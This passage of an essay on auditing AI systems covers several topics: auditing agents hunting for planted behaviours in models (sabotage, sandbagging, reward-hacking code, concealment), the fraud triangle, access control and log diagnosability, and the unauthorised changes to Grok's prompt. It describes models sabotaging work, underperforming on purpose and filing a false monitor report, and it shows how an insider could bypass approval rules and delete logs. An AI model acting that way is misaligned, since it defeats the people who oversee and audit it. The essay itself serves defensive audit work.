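Having more data to search did not always help. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the fictional study, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem had arisen in the later stages, so they mostly looked there.

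Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools more broadly, on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them. The behaviours included constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

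The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts. On the models hardest to audit, its success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

The white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. This does not necessarily contradict the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient, because the agent often had useful evidence and failed to interpret it. A better investigator might have learned more from the same access. For example, one model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A white-box tool detected internal activity related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

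### Innocent models and false accusations

All 56 models in that study had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had none. Other experiments have included models with no planted behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two that had no such training. They did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results.

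The human auditor classified all five models correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be a saboteur and each innocent model less than 50% likely. Without the human, the AI agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other kinds of bad behaviour. One of the innocent models had even given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

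The auditor's success also depended on how often the saboteurs misbehaved. If a model sabotaged 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, 2,100 tests would expose it about 88% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be only about 19%. Anthropic's researchers designed their tests to provoke bad behaviour rather than choosing tasks at random, so the real chance of detection could be higher, but it would be lower if the saboteurs behaved well whenever they recognised a test.

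In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set auditors a harder task. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. A team from the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners tried to fool the auditors by training two models to sandbag and three innocent ones that had odd but harmless habits.

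After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three innocent ones, largely because the harmless habits looked suspicious. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they got two of the five right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to establish a general error rate, but the result shows that a search can fail badly when someone has prepared for it.

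The additional training used a single correct example from the test, and it brought both sandbagging models to their full ability. Some innocent models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could still use this method to measure more accurately what a model can do, without learning whether it had been hiding anything.

AI auditors can also make false accusations when nobody is trying to fool them. In an experiment from *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from a model and had to either describe the model's hidden goal or conclude that it had none. One of the models was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama with no planted goal. When the researchers instructed Llama not to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly cleared it in only 8% of trials. Under two other sets of instructions,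 the auditor cleared it in about 50%.

Most of the false reports described something vague, such as a goal of maximising user engagement, which an auditor could attribute to almost any model. Such a report is weak evidence of a planted goal. A report that a model favours one supplier would be more useful, because the auditor could compare how the model treats that supplier and others, and look for the cause in the training data.

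## Pressure, opportunity, rationalization and opacity

An auditor who finds that someone trained a model to favour one supplier may still want to know why, and whether a colleague might do the same. Financial auditors usually approach such questions with the fraud triangle, the theory that people commit fraud when they feel pressure, see an opportunity and can excuse the act to themselves. *The Fraud Triangle and Tax Evasion* (Lederman, 2021) calls it the preeminent framework for analysing fraud in the accounting literature, although legal scholars who study tax evasion have largely not used it. Zweers and colleagues apply all three conditions to AI systems and add a fourth, technical opacity, which means that it is difficult to observe or understand what a system does.

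### The embezzlers behind the triangle

The triangle grew out of the work of Donald Cressey, an American sociologist who studied why people in positions of financial trust violate that trust, and who published *Other People's Money* on the subject in 1953. In *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (1952), he described interviewing about 65 inmates of the Illinois state prison at Joliet, 20 at a California prison in Chino and 40 at the federal penitentiary in Terre Haute, Indiana. He spoke to them often and at length over two years. All had accepted a position of trust in good faith and later violated it by committing a crime, usually embezzlement or a similar offense.

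ACFE's *The Fraud Triangle* reproduces Cressey's conclusion that trusted people turn to crime when they believe they have a financial problem they cannot share with anyone, realise they could solve it secretly by abusing their position, and can describe the act to themselves in words that let them go on feeling trustworthy. For instance, a bookkeeper ashamed of his gambling debts might notice that nobody checks the petty cash and tell himself he is only borrowing it.

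In Cressey's account, the excuse comes before the crime and helps make it possible. Yet in at least 80% of cases, neither he nor the prisoner could identify where the excuse had come from. The men mentioned general attitudes picked up at some vague point in their lives. Some independent businessmen who had misused deposits thought their conduct was very close to ordinary business practice.

Cressey also found that embezzlers had learned their methods at work, not from other criminals as he had expected. One accountant explained that accounting courses teach students how to detect embezzlement, and "you sort of absorb it". All but one of the prisoners said anyone in the same job could have used the same methods. The exception claimed to have invented his method, but Cressey doubted this because people in similar jobs all over the United States were using it.

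### From three findings to a triangle

Tickner and Button (2021), in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle*, report that Cressey never used the expression "fraud triangle" and trace two of his three factors to work that Svend Riemer published in 1941. Wichita State University's *Fraud Triangle Primer* (2019) traces the triangle to a seminar on fraud that Steve Albrecht, an accounting professor, gave at a paper company in the late 1970s, where a participant noticed a likeness to the fire triangle. A fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen, and goes out if it loses any one of them. Albrecht reasoned that removing pressure, opportunity or rationalization would likewise prevent fraud.

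Later research has not fully supported the analogy. Removing one condition is sure to prevent fraud only if fraud cannot happen without that condition. In *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, Klenowski and Copes (2013) repeated Cressey's study with 25 men in federal prison for crimes they had committed at work. They found strong evidence that the men had excused their crimes to themselves, but about half mentioned no problem they had felt unable to share.

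Auditors now use a looser version of the theory. Any incentive or pressure can replace Cressey's secret problem, and ISA 240 describes the three conditions as generally present, "individually or in combination", when fraud exists. An auditor who finds only one of them therefore can't rule fraud out. Cressey himself made only modest practical claims for his theory. Moore and Pope (2026), in *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises*, quote a 1973 edition of his book, in which he said that he had given prevention only four pages and that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever used those ideas.

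### Pressure

Pressure is whatever gives someone a reason to commit fraud, including the hope of a reward. The risk factors in ISA 240 include managers who receive a large part of their pay for meeting aggressive targets for profit or the share price. They also include managers who have personally guaranteed the company's debts and could lose their own money if it failed. For theft, the standard mentions employees who have personal debts or expect to lose their jobs.

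Zweers and colleagues argue that an AI system feels no financial or emotional stress, so pressure acts on the organisation that builds or uses it. A lender that needs investors might design its system to classify risky applicants as safe, because a high approval rate looks like growth. A company that sells advertising might adjust its recommendation algorithm to exaggerate how many people engage with its content.

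They present this as a departure from the traditional triangle, in which a person with money troubles steals from an employer. That fairly describes Cressey's prisoners, but not current auditing standards. Most of the pressures that ISA 240 lists for false accounts already concern the whole company, such as fierce competition or the expectations of investment analysts. People in AI companies can also still have private motives. An engineer with gambling debts might accept a bribe to add false records to the training data, even if the employer is profitable and sets modest targets. An auditor who asked only about pressures on the organisation would miss this risk.

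### Opportunity

Under ISA 240, a *perceived* opportunity to commit fraud may exist when someone believes they can override a control because they hold a position of trust or know of a particular weakness. Its examples include giving one employee duties that different people should perform, and letting employees in key control jobs go without holidays. A cashier who is never away does not have to worry that a replacement will notice something odd in the books.

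An auditor who maps conditions mostly finds actual opportunities, which can differ from the ones employees perceive. Suppose nobody at the lender reads the settings log, but the staff believe the compliance department checks it every week. The weakness is real, but it may not tempt anyone until someone learns that the log goes unread. If the staff believe nobody reads the log when somebody does, an employee may try to cheat and get caught. Auditors can therefore benefit from asking employees whether they think a control works, as well as testing it.

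Zweers and colleagues consider opportunity in AI systems "an institutional phenomenon" that depends more on missing safeguards and unclear responsibility than on any one person's access. They describe a company that configures a system to reclassify invoices or interpret contracts in the company's favour. If no department is responsible for checking the outputs, the practice can continue until it seems normal.

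This account understates the importance of individual access. A company could have a review committee, written policies and a named owner for each model, and still have one administrator who can change a model on their own. The paper's own first question for diagnosis, whether someone could interfere without being noticed or needing permission, applies directly to that administrator.

### Rationalization

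Rationalization is the reasoning people use to make a dishonest act acceptable to themselves. ISA 240 mentions managers who repeatedly defend doubtful accounting by arguing that the amounts are too small to matter, and employees who take assets in a severe recession, intending to pay the company back. The second excuse is much like the "borrowing" that prisoners described to Cressey.

Zweers and colleagues treat rationalization in organisations that build or use AI as collective rather than individual. A company might promote misleading content because it keeps people on the site and brings in advertising money, and describe this internally as "performance optimization" or a technical compromise. Staff do not deny what the system does, but they stop thinking of it as deception. Complexity makes this easier because people can blame the outcome on a system that nobody fully understands.

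This is close to Cressey's account. The prisoners he studied also drew their excuses from the culture around them, and he noted that some businesses expect newcomers to accept dishonest practices if they want to keep their jobs. The main difference for an auditor is that a team that has to agree on a design often explains its reasons in writing, whereas an individual may never tell anyone their excuse. The lender's auditor could read why the team decided that changes to the approval score did not need a second person's approval. "We are too small for that" may be true, but a dishonest manager could also have written it as a convenient excuse.

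### The case for a fourth condition

Zweers and colleagues call their model the AI-Fraud Diamond. They argue that the fraud triangle assumes an investigator can observe a fraudulent act, reconstruct it and connect it to somebody's decision. Investigators cannot do this with many AI systems, because even the developers cannot fully explain the outputs. In their account, opportunity is a gap in governance or control that a person can exploit, while opacity is a property of the system and can persist even in an organisation with strong governance.

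Suppose the lender fixes every weakness in its controls, so that nobody can change the approval score alone or edit the log. Its model, a large neural network, approves far more applicants from one broker than from the others. An engineer may have planted false records in the training data before the new controls existed, or the broker may have more reliable clients. The reviewer may be unable to tell which by looking at the model. The lender might need a simpler model, better tools for inspecting this one, or a study of how the broker's clients repay their loans, because another approval rule would not help.

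Opacity and weak controls therefore call for different remedies, so there is good reason to examine them separately. This does not make opacity a separate condition for fraud. If the engineer relied on the model's complexity to hide the false records, opacity gave the engineer a chance to cheat unseen, which is what auditors ordinarily mean by opportunity. To show that opacity is more than a kind of opportunity, Zweers and colleagues need a fraud that can happen without anyone exploiting anything, and they offer their billing system as an example.

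### A billing system that learns to overcharge

Zweers and colleagues do not specify how the healthcare provider's billing system learns to exaggerate diagnoses, but its training could explain it. If the developers reward the system for how much each insurance claim brings in, and reporting a chest infection as pneumonia brings in more, training will reinforce the exaggeration each time an insurer pays.

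Pressure, opportunity and opacity could well be present, since the provider wants revenue, nobody compares the claims with the doctors' notes, and the pattern is hard to spot inside the model. Rationalization is missing, because people cannot rationalize something they don't know about. Yet Zweers and colleagues describe rationalization as a necessary precondition for fraud in the original triangle, and say that it remains valid for AI.

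The example also conflicts with Zweers and colleagues' definition of fraud in AI systems as the "intentional misuse of data, models, or outcomes", which requires intent, as ISA 240 does. They also argue that detecting fraud depends on identifying intent. But they write that AI-enabled deception may involve no clear human intent, and they classify the overbilling as fraud "without any direct human manipulation". Either the overbilling is not fraud when it begins, or their definition is wrong to require intent.

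One solution is to treat only the people who knowingly leave the system running as wrongdoers. Suppose the overbilling starts in March, and in June an analyst shows the finance director that the system reports twice as many serious diagnoses as the doctors' notes support. The director tells the analyst to drop the subject, and the claims keep going out. From June, the director is deceiving the insurers for the provider's gain. The auditor then has to establish who knew about the overbilling, and when, from messages, complaints and the insurers' queries.

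Zweers and colleagues come close to this solution elsewhere in their paper, where they write that AI systems which reproduce old inequalities become tools for fraud when organisations *knowingly* deploy them and present them as objective. The same test would work for the billing system. It would also apply to a developer who chose to reward high payments because they expected the system to exaggerate, and the fraud would then begin when the system was designed.

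The test is harder to apply to a director who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking. A court might have to decide whether that amounts to intent. The auditor can still report that the director refused to have the claims checked, which is a fact about the organisation regardless of what the director intended.

The other option is to call the overbilling harm or error rather than fraud. Insurers have still lost money, and patients may have false diagnoses on their records. The provider may have to repay what it received, and if the sums are material, a financial auditor must deal with the misstatement whatever its cause. Calling it error also avoids accusing staff who knew nothing. But an audit confined to fraud might then overlook the problem, or managers might find it convenient to stay ignorant, so an audit of such a system should cover harmful errors too.

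The two solutions are compatible. The overbilling is a harmful error until June and a fraud by the director afterwards. Dropping intent from the definition would be much worse, because any fault that happened to benefit a system's owner could then count as fraud. Auditors would also lose the distinction that determines when they must treat somebody as a suspect.

On this reading, opacity helps an error go unnoticed before June and helps the director hide a fraud after June. In the later period, opacity is hard to distinguish from opportunity.

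### What four auditors thought of it

The four auditors whom Zweers and colleagues interviewed about their model had experience at two of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. One was a consultant on fraud risk, one a senior director who specialised in soft controls, such as workplace culture, and one a senior associate in finance. The fourth was a former auditor doing doctoral research on IT auditing. The interviews were semi-structured, with five prepared themes and room for further questions. The themes were fraud in complex systems, the limits of the triangle, technical opacity as a structural risk, the interviewees' views on the new model, and the difficulties of using it.

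The interviewees disagreed about whether opacity is just a form of opportunity, and each of them supplied arguments on both sides.

| Auditor's specialism | For a separate condition | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud risk management | Some systems are too complex to audit, so the risk becomes invisible and goes beyond opportunity | People can exploit an AI system like any other weak process, so the triangle already covers it |
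| Soft controls | A name forces auditors to look at risks they would otherwise overlook | Without a clear definition, it is a vague label that confuses non-technical teams |
| Finance | The design of the system creates blind spots, not only the people who use it | The triangle's strength is its simplicity, and another condition weakens it |
| Digital assurance | Fraud can hide in complexity without clear intent or opportunity | Most audit teams lack the skills to assess opacity, so adding it gives them theory and little else |

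The fraud-risk consultant said both that opacity goes beyond opportunity and that a lack of technical knowledge "still fits within the opportunity element". The answers therefore don't split evenly, although the discussion of them presents the first two auditors as defending the triangle and the other two as more sympathetic to a fourth condition.

The interviews offer useful arguments but do little to validate the model. Zweers and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they did not test the model in an actual audit. The preset themes may also have encouraged agreement, since one of them already described opacity as a structural risk. A more informative test would give two groups of auditors the same AI system with a known weakness, one group using the three conditions without opacity and the other using all four, and compare how often each group finds the weakness.

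The defenders of the triangle have the better case on the definition. ISA 240 already lists an overly complex IT environment as an opportunity for false accounting. It also lists managers' limited understanding of IT as an opportunity for theft, because it lets IT employees steal. The fraud-risk consultant similarly said that people who understand the technology "can take a lot of advantage" of those who don't.

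The opportunity in these cases arises because some people understand the system better than those who should be checking them. If nobody understood it at all, a would-be fraudster would also have trouble manipulating it, though not always serious trouble. Someone can add a thousand false records that favour one supplier and then check whether the model's recommendations have changed, without knowing how the model stores what it learns from those records.

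The soft-controls specialist saw no need for a fourth condition, but made the most practical suggestion for using the idea, which was to break opacity into three audit questions: who controls the model, whether anyone has documented its logic, and whether anyone can verify its results. The first is an ordinary question about controls. The other two are likely to need a technical expert, and a financial auditor thinking only of "opportunity" might not think to bring one. Opacity probably belongs under opportunity, but with its own questions and specialists.

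### Objections to the triangle itself

Critics attacked the triangle long before anyone applied it to AI. A common complaint is that Cressey interviewed only convicts, so he could not show how many honest bookkeepers had the same debts and had heard the same excuses. His study therefore cannot explain why only some people under pressure steal. Moore and Pope also report criticism that his subjects were men who had already been caught, and that women's motives may differ.

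His definition of the crime narrowed the group further, since it covered only people who had accepted their positions in good faith and so excluded anyone who takes a job in order to steal. Boyle and Hermanson, in *The Fraud Prevention Pyramid*, call these repeat offenders predators and distinguish them from first-time offenders who fall on hard times and "borrow" from their employers. Predators tend to choose smaller private companies and to take large sums quickly. Boyle and Hermanson also cite an argument that opportunity is the only part of the triangle that matters for executives who are narcissistic, manipulative or without remorse, because pressure and rationalization are irrelevant to them.

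In the triangle's defense, later research has not relied on Cressey's prisoners alone. Moore and Pope, themselves critics, cite a 2020 review in which 32 of 33 studies supported at least one of the three elements and 27 supported all three. This makes it unlikely that the triangle is merely a product of American prisons in the 1940s. However, support for at least one element is an easy standard to meet, and a theory that describes known frauds well may not help much in predicting new ones.

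Another objection is that auditors can't see what people feel or think. This objection is especially strong against Cressey's version, which requires a problem that the person is determined to hide. ISA 240 acknowledges that an auditor may not be able to observe the attitudes that allow people to rationalize fraud, but suggests that the auditor may still learn of them while studying the organisation's culture and oversight. Managers who tolerate petty theft, or who keep arguing that a misstatement is too small to correct, reveal something about what they consider acceptable. Such evidence is more informative about a workplace than about any one person in it, and it would be unfair to treat an employee as a suspect because of a guess about their debts or character.

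The triangle is weakest on frauds that people commit together. *The Role of Power in Financial Statement Fraud Schemes* observes that research has suggested how one individual becomes involved in false accounting, but not how groups do. Collusion also defeats many of the controls meant to remove opportunity. If the lender requires a second person to approve any change to the score, and that person is the manager's friend, the log will look in order because it shows both approvals.

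Moore and Pope illustrate the problem with a case from Arkansas, whose first state legislature created two banks in 1836. Both stopped paying out coin in late 1839, although one bank's charter strictly prohibited this. According to a historian they cite, the banks had not run out of money. Loans to legislators were due, and some of the borrowers were also bank directors who did not want to foreclose on themselves. An auditor could have listed each man's debts and opportunities and still missed the main point, that the borrowers, lenders and lawmakers were partly the same people.

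Lokanan (2015), in *Challenges to the fraud triangle*, argues that the triangle attributes fraud to weak individual morals, ignores wider social influences, and is therefore not an adequate tool for detecting fraud. Glebovskiy (2021), in *The Fraud Triangle and Model of Criminogenesis*, also objects to its focus on individual perpetrators.

The first part of this criticism applies better to Cressey than to ISA 240, whose risk factors include an ineffective board, domination by a small group and failure to create an honest culture. It also applies less to Zweers and colleagues, who if anything emphasise the organisation too much. The second part concerns detection, for which the triangle is poorly suited. It can help auditors identify where fraud might occur and what might drive it, but to detect fraud they have to search for signs of it.

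### Capability, the earlier fourth element

In 2004, before the AI-Fraud Diamond, David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson proposed a "fraud diamond" that added capability to the triangle's three elements. Boyle and Hermanson describe capability as the skills and personality needed to commit fraud, including intelligence, a suitable position, a large ego, resistance to stress, and a talent for lying and for coercing others. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors without peers and other signs of fraud capability* explains that a large fraud requires both an opportunity and a person able to exploit it.

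Cressey's interviews seem to suggest that fraud takes no special ability, since nearly all the prisoners thought that anyone in their job could have done the same, but they were talking about technique. Many of them also said that they had been on good terms with the people who should have checked their work, and that somebody less well liked might have failed. Cressey did not count this as a skill, but Wolfe and Hermanson might well have. The ability needed probably also depends on the size of the fraud. Stealing from the petty cash takes little, while keeping false accounts going for years may require someone who can lie convincingly to auditors and frighten subordinates into silence.

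Capability's place in the theory has been unsettled. In *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments*, Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson (2015) later suggested combining it with rationalization into one element covering all the perpetrator's characteristics, which would turn the diamond back into a triangle. They also noted that nobody had tested the triangle empirically against rivals such as the diamond. Other writers have kept adding elements. Moore and Pope list a pentagon that includes arrogance, a hexagon that also includes collusion, and a star with seven elements. Each addition may describe some frauds better, but a model that includes every possible factor gives an auditor little idea where to start.

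The more opaque an AI model is, the fewer people are capable of manipulating its inner workings, and the harder it is for anyone else to notice when they do. An auditor trying to identify who could have planted a subtle flaw in the weights can reasonably begin with the engineers who know how to train the model. They learned that skill in their ordinary work, as Cressey's accountants did.

Other kinds of interference don't require that expertise. The lender's manager lowered the approval score by changing a single number, which anyone with the same access could have done.

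## Who could interfere without permission or without being noticed

An auditor's map of the system should include anyone who could have changed the lender's approval score, even people who have nothing to do with loans. Zweers and colleagues ask about unapproved or unnoticed interference. A person may be able to act without anyone's approval but not without leaving a trace, or the reverse.

### Two powers and four combinations

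A trace is a record that an outsider could later use to establish that a change happened, even if nobody noticed the change at the time. If the lender logs every change to the approval score but nobody reads the log, a change may go unnoticed for years, yet an auditor who opens the log will find it.

| What the person can do | Example at the lender | What still protects the lender |
|---|---|---|
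| Act only with approval, and leave a trace | An analyst proposes a new score, a colleague approves it, and the log records both names | A wrongdoer must deceive or recruit the colleague, and the record remains |
| Act only with approval, but leave no trace | Two managers agree on a change by phone, and a technician makes it in a system that keeps no log | The judgement and honesty of the person who approves |
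| Act alone, but leave a trace | An engineer on night duty can switch off a faulty filter, and the log records it | Someone can find the change and reverse it, perhaps after it has done harm |
| Act alone and leave no trace | A manager changes the score and then edits the log | Only evidence from elsewhere, such as the loan files |

Requiring approval can stop a harmful change before it happens, while a record only helps people find and reverse it afterwards. A company can still have good reasons to let someone act alone. If a chatbot starts giving out customers' addresses at 3 a.m., an engineer who must wake a colleague for approval will take longer to switch it off. Letting the engineer act alone is less risky if they cannot edit the log of their actions.

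Approval without a record may not be enough. The colleague who approved the change may have misunderstood it, may be a friend of the person who asked for it, or may have left the company by the time an auditor asks about it. This case is easy to overlook because the approval seems sufficient.

The same person can also have different powers over different parts of a system. The lender's manager might need permission to change the training code but not to change the approval score, so the map needs a separate entry for each combination of person and part.

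### Who can gain which rights

To find out who can act without approval, the auditor needs to know what each person can do. Computer scientists describe this with an access matrix, which Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. It is a table with a row for each person or program and a column for each thing they might act on. Each cell lists what that person or program may do to that thing, such as read, change or delete it.

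The matrix describes current rights, but some rights let people acquire others. A helpdesk technician who has no right to change the lender's approval score could still change the score if they can reset the manager's password and log in as the manager. Effective access means everything that a person or program can do to a system, including through rights it could acquire by using those it has, so the technician's effective access includes changing the score.

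Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no procedure can work out effective access for every system. In their model, a system has an access matrix and a fixed set of commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes a person, program or file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not contain it before.

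The proof shows that an access matrix can simulate any computer program. The cells hold the program's memory, the commands carry out its steps, and a chosen right leaks only if the program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether a program will halt. A general procedure for finding leaks would decide this, so it cannot exist either.

This is less of a problem for auditors than it sounds, because they only have to examine one company's system, not every possible one. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that a computer can answer the question if no command creates new people or objects, although finding the exact answer may take impractically long. As a shortcut, an auditor with a fixed list of people and objects can start with the rights everyone has now, add every right that some command would let them gain, and repeat until there are no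 new rights to add.

Suppose the list has 20 people and programs, each with an account that others might take over, and 10 parts of the AI system. With four kinds of right, the matrix has room for 20 × (20 + 10) × 4 = 2,400 entries, so the auditor must stop after at most 2,400 additions. The shortcut ignores any rights lost along the way, so it may overstate what people and programs can do, but it will not miss a leak if the list of commands is complete.

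The take-grant model allows only a few simple commands, which makes the question tractable. It represents a system as a diagram in which an arrow from one person, program or file to another shows the first one's rights over the second. Anyone with a "take" right over something can acquire any rights it has, and anyone with a "grant" right over something can give it any rights they have. People can also create new objects and give up rights.

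In this model, a computer can decide, in time proportional to the size of the diagram, whether a person could ever gain a given right. But that calculation assumes that everyone cooperates. An auditor also wants to know what somebody could do against the wishes of the people in charge. Lawrence Snyder addressed this in 1981 with a test called "can steal". A person can steal a right if they do not have it at the start and can gain it without any of its original holders granting it to them.

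Snyder proved that a person can steal a right exactly when they can gain a take right over someone or something that already holds it. The helpdesk technician meets this test, because the power to reset the manager's password is in effect a take right over the manager's account. The manager doesn't have to agree and may not know. Snyder also studied how many people must conspire to pass a right along, which could help an auditor rank the routes on a map. A route that one person can follow alone usually deserves attention before one that needs four accomplices.

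Real approval rules are more complicated than take and grant. A rule may require approval from any two of five reviewers, or apply only to certain files. The auditor can handle much of this by giving each rule its own column in the matrix, as something a person can change, because anyone who can rewrite a rule can then do what it forbids.

### When a change must show in the records

An auditor interviewed by Zweers and colleagues asked of AI systems, "Is the system even built to allow us to detect it?" Engineers who monitor factories and networks ask much the same question about faults. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues gave them an exact way to answer it, using a property called diagnosability.

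They describe a system's history as a sequence of events. The system logs some events and not others, and the fault is an event that it does not log. Let s be any history that ends with the fault, and t any continuation of it. Let P(st) be the record of the whole history st, which consists of its logged events in order. The fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that:

whenever t contains at least n events, every possible history with the record P(st) includes the fault.

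So at most n events after the fault, the record no longer fits any history without the fault. A computer can check whether this holds by searching for two endless histories, one with the fault and one without, that leave the same record. If such a pair exists, someone could watch the record forever without learning whether the fault had happened.

Suppose the lender's manager logs in, changes the approval score, deletes the log entry for the change and logs out. The log then contains only a login and a logout. It would look the same if the manager had logged in to read a report, so the change is not diagnosable.

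Now suppose a separate program copies the score at the start of every hour to a store that the manager cannot edit. Any change that lasts an hour or more must appear in at least one copy. But a manager who lowers the score at 2:05 and restores it at 2:50 still leaves no sign of the lower figure. If the program instead copied the score at a random moment in each hour, it would have a 75% chance of catching that change, and a 99.9% chance of catching at least one if the manager did the same thing on five days. That would be useful, but diagnosability requires certainty, which the lender could get by having the system send every change to the separate store as it happens.

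Sampath and colleagues also let engineers sort faults into types and ask whether the record will show which type occurred. An auditor can treat changes by different people as different types. Where engineers share a password, the log may show that a change was made but not who made it.

The term "diagnosable" is a little confusing in an audit because it concerns whether detection can succeed. A diagnosable fault is one that the records will reveal. Checking whether the records are good enough is part of diagnosis, because an auditor can do it before anybody has done anything wrong. The guarantee that the records will reveal a fault fails if the auditor overlooked a way to stop or edit the log, and it does not ensure that anyone reads the log.

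### How to draw the map

An auditor can combine these ideas into a procedure with seven steps.

1. List the parts that someone could alter. The seven parts of an AI system, from training data to logs, are a good start. Add the approval rules, the list of accounts and the tools that put changes into service, since someone who controls these may control the rest.
2. List the actors. These include staff, administrators, suppliers, outsiders who publish material that the developer collects for training, and AI agents with passwords or keys of their own.
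3. Work out each actor's effective access. Enter the rights they have now, then add those they could gain, until no more appear.
4. Find out what approval each change needs. Check whether software blocks an unapproved change or a written policy merely forbids it, and whether people can approve their own requests.
5. Find out what trace each change leaves. Ask whether the record would look any different if the change had never happened, and whether it identifies the person responsible.
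6. Find out who can edit, delete or switch off each record, using effective access again, and who reads it.
7. Assign each pair of actor and part to one of the four combinations, and begin the follow-up work with actors who can act alone and leave no trace.

The third and fourth steps need evidence from the systems themselves. A policy may allow only two people to change the model, while the list of working accounts still includes a contractor who left in the spring.

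Outsiders can influence the training data without appearing in any list of accounts. Zweers and colleagues describe data poisoning, in which attackers put misleading or corrupted data into a training set to push the model towards distorted results, and warn that standard audits largely fail to detect it. Publishing a web page doesn't require the developer's permission. The developer approves the page only by deciding to collect it, and a developer who collects millions of pages can't have a person read each one.

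A broker could give the lender false repayment records for its clients. It could also supply only true records but leave out the clients who defaulted. Checking individual records would not expose the omission, because each would be accurate. The lender would have to compare the broker's records with its own complete list of the loans the broker arranged.

Outside data can also disappear or change after the developer has used it. To trace the data later, the developer has to keep the exact copy used in training, along with its source and date. Without that copy, the only remaining evidence may be in the weights, which are hard to interpret, so a few false records would be very hard to detect.

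An AI agent with its own credentials should have a row in the matrix, as an employee does. Anyone who can write the agent's instructions can also use its rights. For example, a junior analyst who can edit the prompt of an agent with access to the training code effectively has that access too. The developer's list of agents may be incomplete. Zweers and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees use without approval from the IT or compliance department, often as well-meaning attempts to work faster.

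### An engineer, a prompt and a log server

Suppose the lender runs a chatbot that advises borrowers, and an engineer wants it to recommend a cousin's insurance firm. The lender's software will not put a new system prompt into service until a reviewer has approved it. The software reads the number of approvals it needs from a rule, currently set to one, and sends a record of every change to a log server. The three people involved have these rights:

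| | System prompt | Approval rule | Log server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Change, with approval | Change | Read, edit and delete |
| Reviewer | Approve changes | Read | Read |
| Compliance officer | Read | Read | Read |

The engineer can act alone, which someone who looked only at the first column would miss. The engineer can set the number of approvals to zero, add the instruction about the cousin's firm, set the number back to one and delete the log entries for all three changes. The reviewer would receive no request, and the compliance officer would see a log that looked normal. Anyone who compared the prompt with the approved version would still find the added instruction, unless the engineer had removed it first.

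The lender could respond in several ways.

| What the lender changes | Could the engineer change the prompt without approval? | Could the engineer change it without leaving a trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| It requires two reviewers for prompt changes | Yes | Yes |
| It requires the reviewer's approval for changes to the rule | No | Yes, with the reviewer's approval |
| It sends a copy of each log entry to a store that the engineer cannot edit | Yes | No |
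| It protects both the rule and the log | No | No |

Requiring two reviewers would not help here, because the engineer could still set the number of required approvals to zero. Protecting the rule closes the first gap, because the engineer could then change the prompt only with the reviewer's agreement. The two of them could still conspire and delete the evidence. Protecting the log closes the second gap, because the first entry in the new store would show the engineer lowering the number of approvals. The compliance officer could receive an alert at that moment, before the engineer changed the prompt.

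If the lender can make only one of these two changes at first, it should choose based on how much harm a bad prompt could do before somebody reversed it. A reliable log may be enough for a few weeks if the chatbot recommends insurance, but if it can transfer customers' money, the lender should protect the approval rule first.

Both fixes rest on assumptions that the auditor must check. The software has to send its entries directly to the new store, or the engineer could delete them on the way. The engineer must also be unable to alter the software. Somebody has to run the new store, and if the engineer can reset that person's password, the second gap reopens. The auditor therefore has to work out everyone's effective access again after each fix.

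With both fixes in place, the engineer and the reviewer could still conspire to promote the cousin's firm. But the record would show both their names, and an auditor could ask them to explain it.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

In 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, reported two unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt. Users discovered the first in February because xAI let them read the prompt. The change included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's founder, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

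xAI reversed the change, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". He was half right. The open prompt gave outsiders a trace, and they used it. But a single employee had been able to change the instructions of a public chatbot without a second person's agreement, and Babuschkin's explanation, that the employee had not yet fully absorbed the company's culture, did nothing to remove that power.

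The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI acknowledged that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. By May, then, xAI required review, but at least one person could still change the prompt without it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI restored the earlier version of the prompt.

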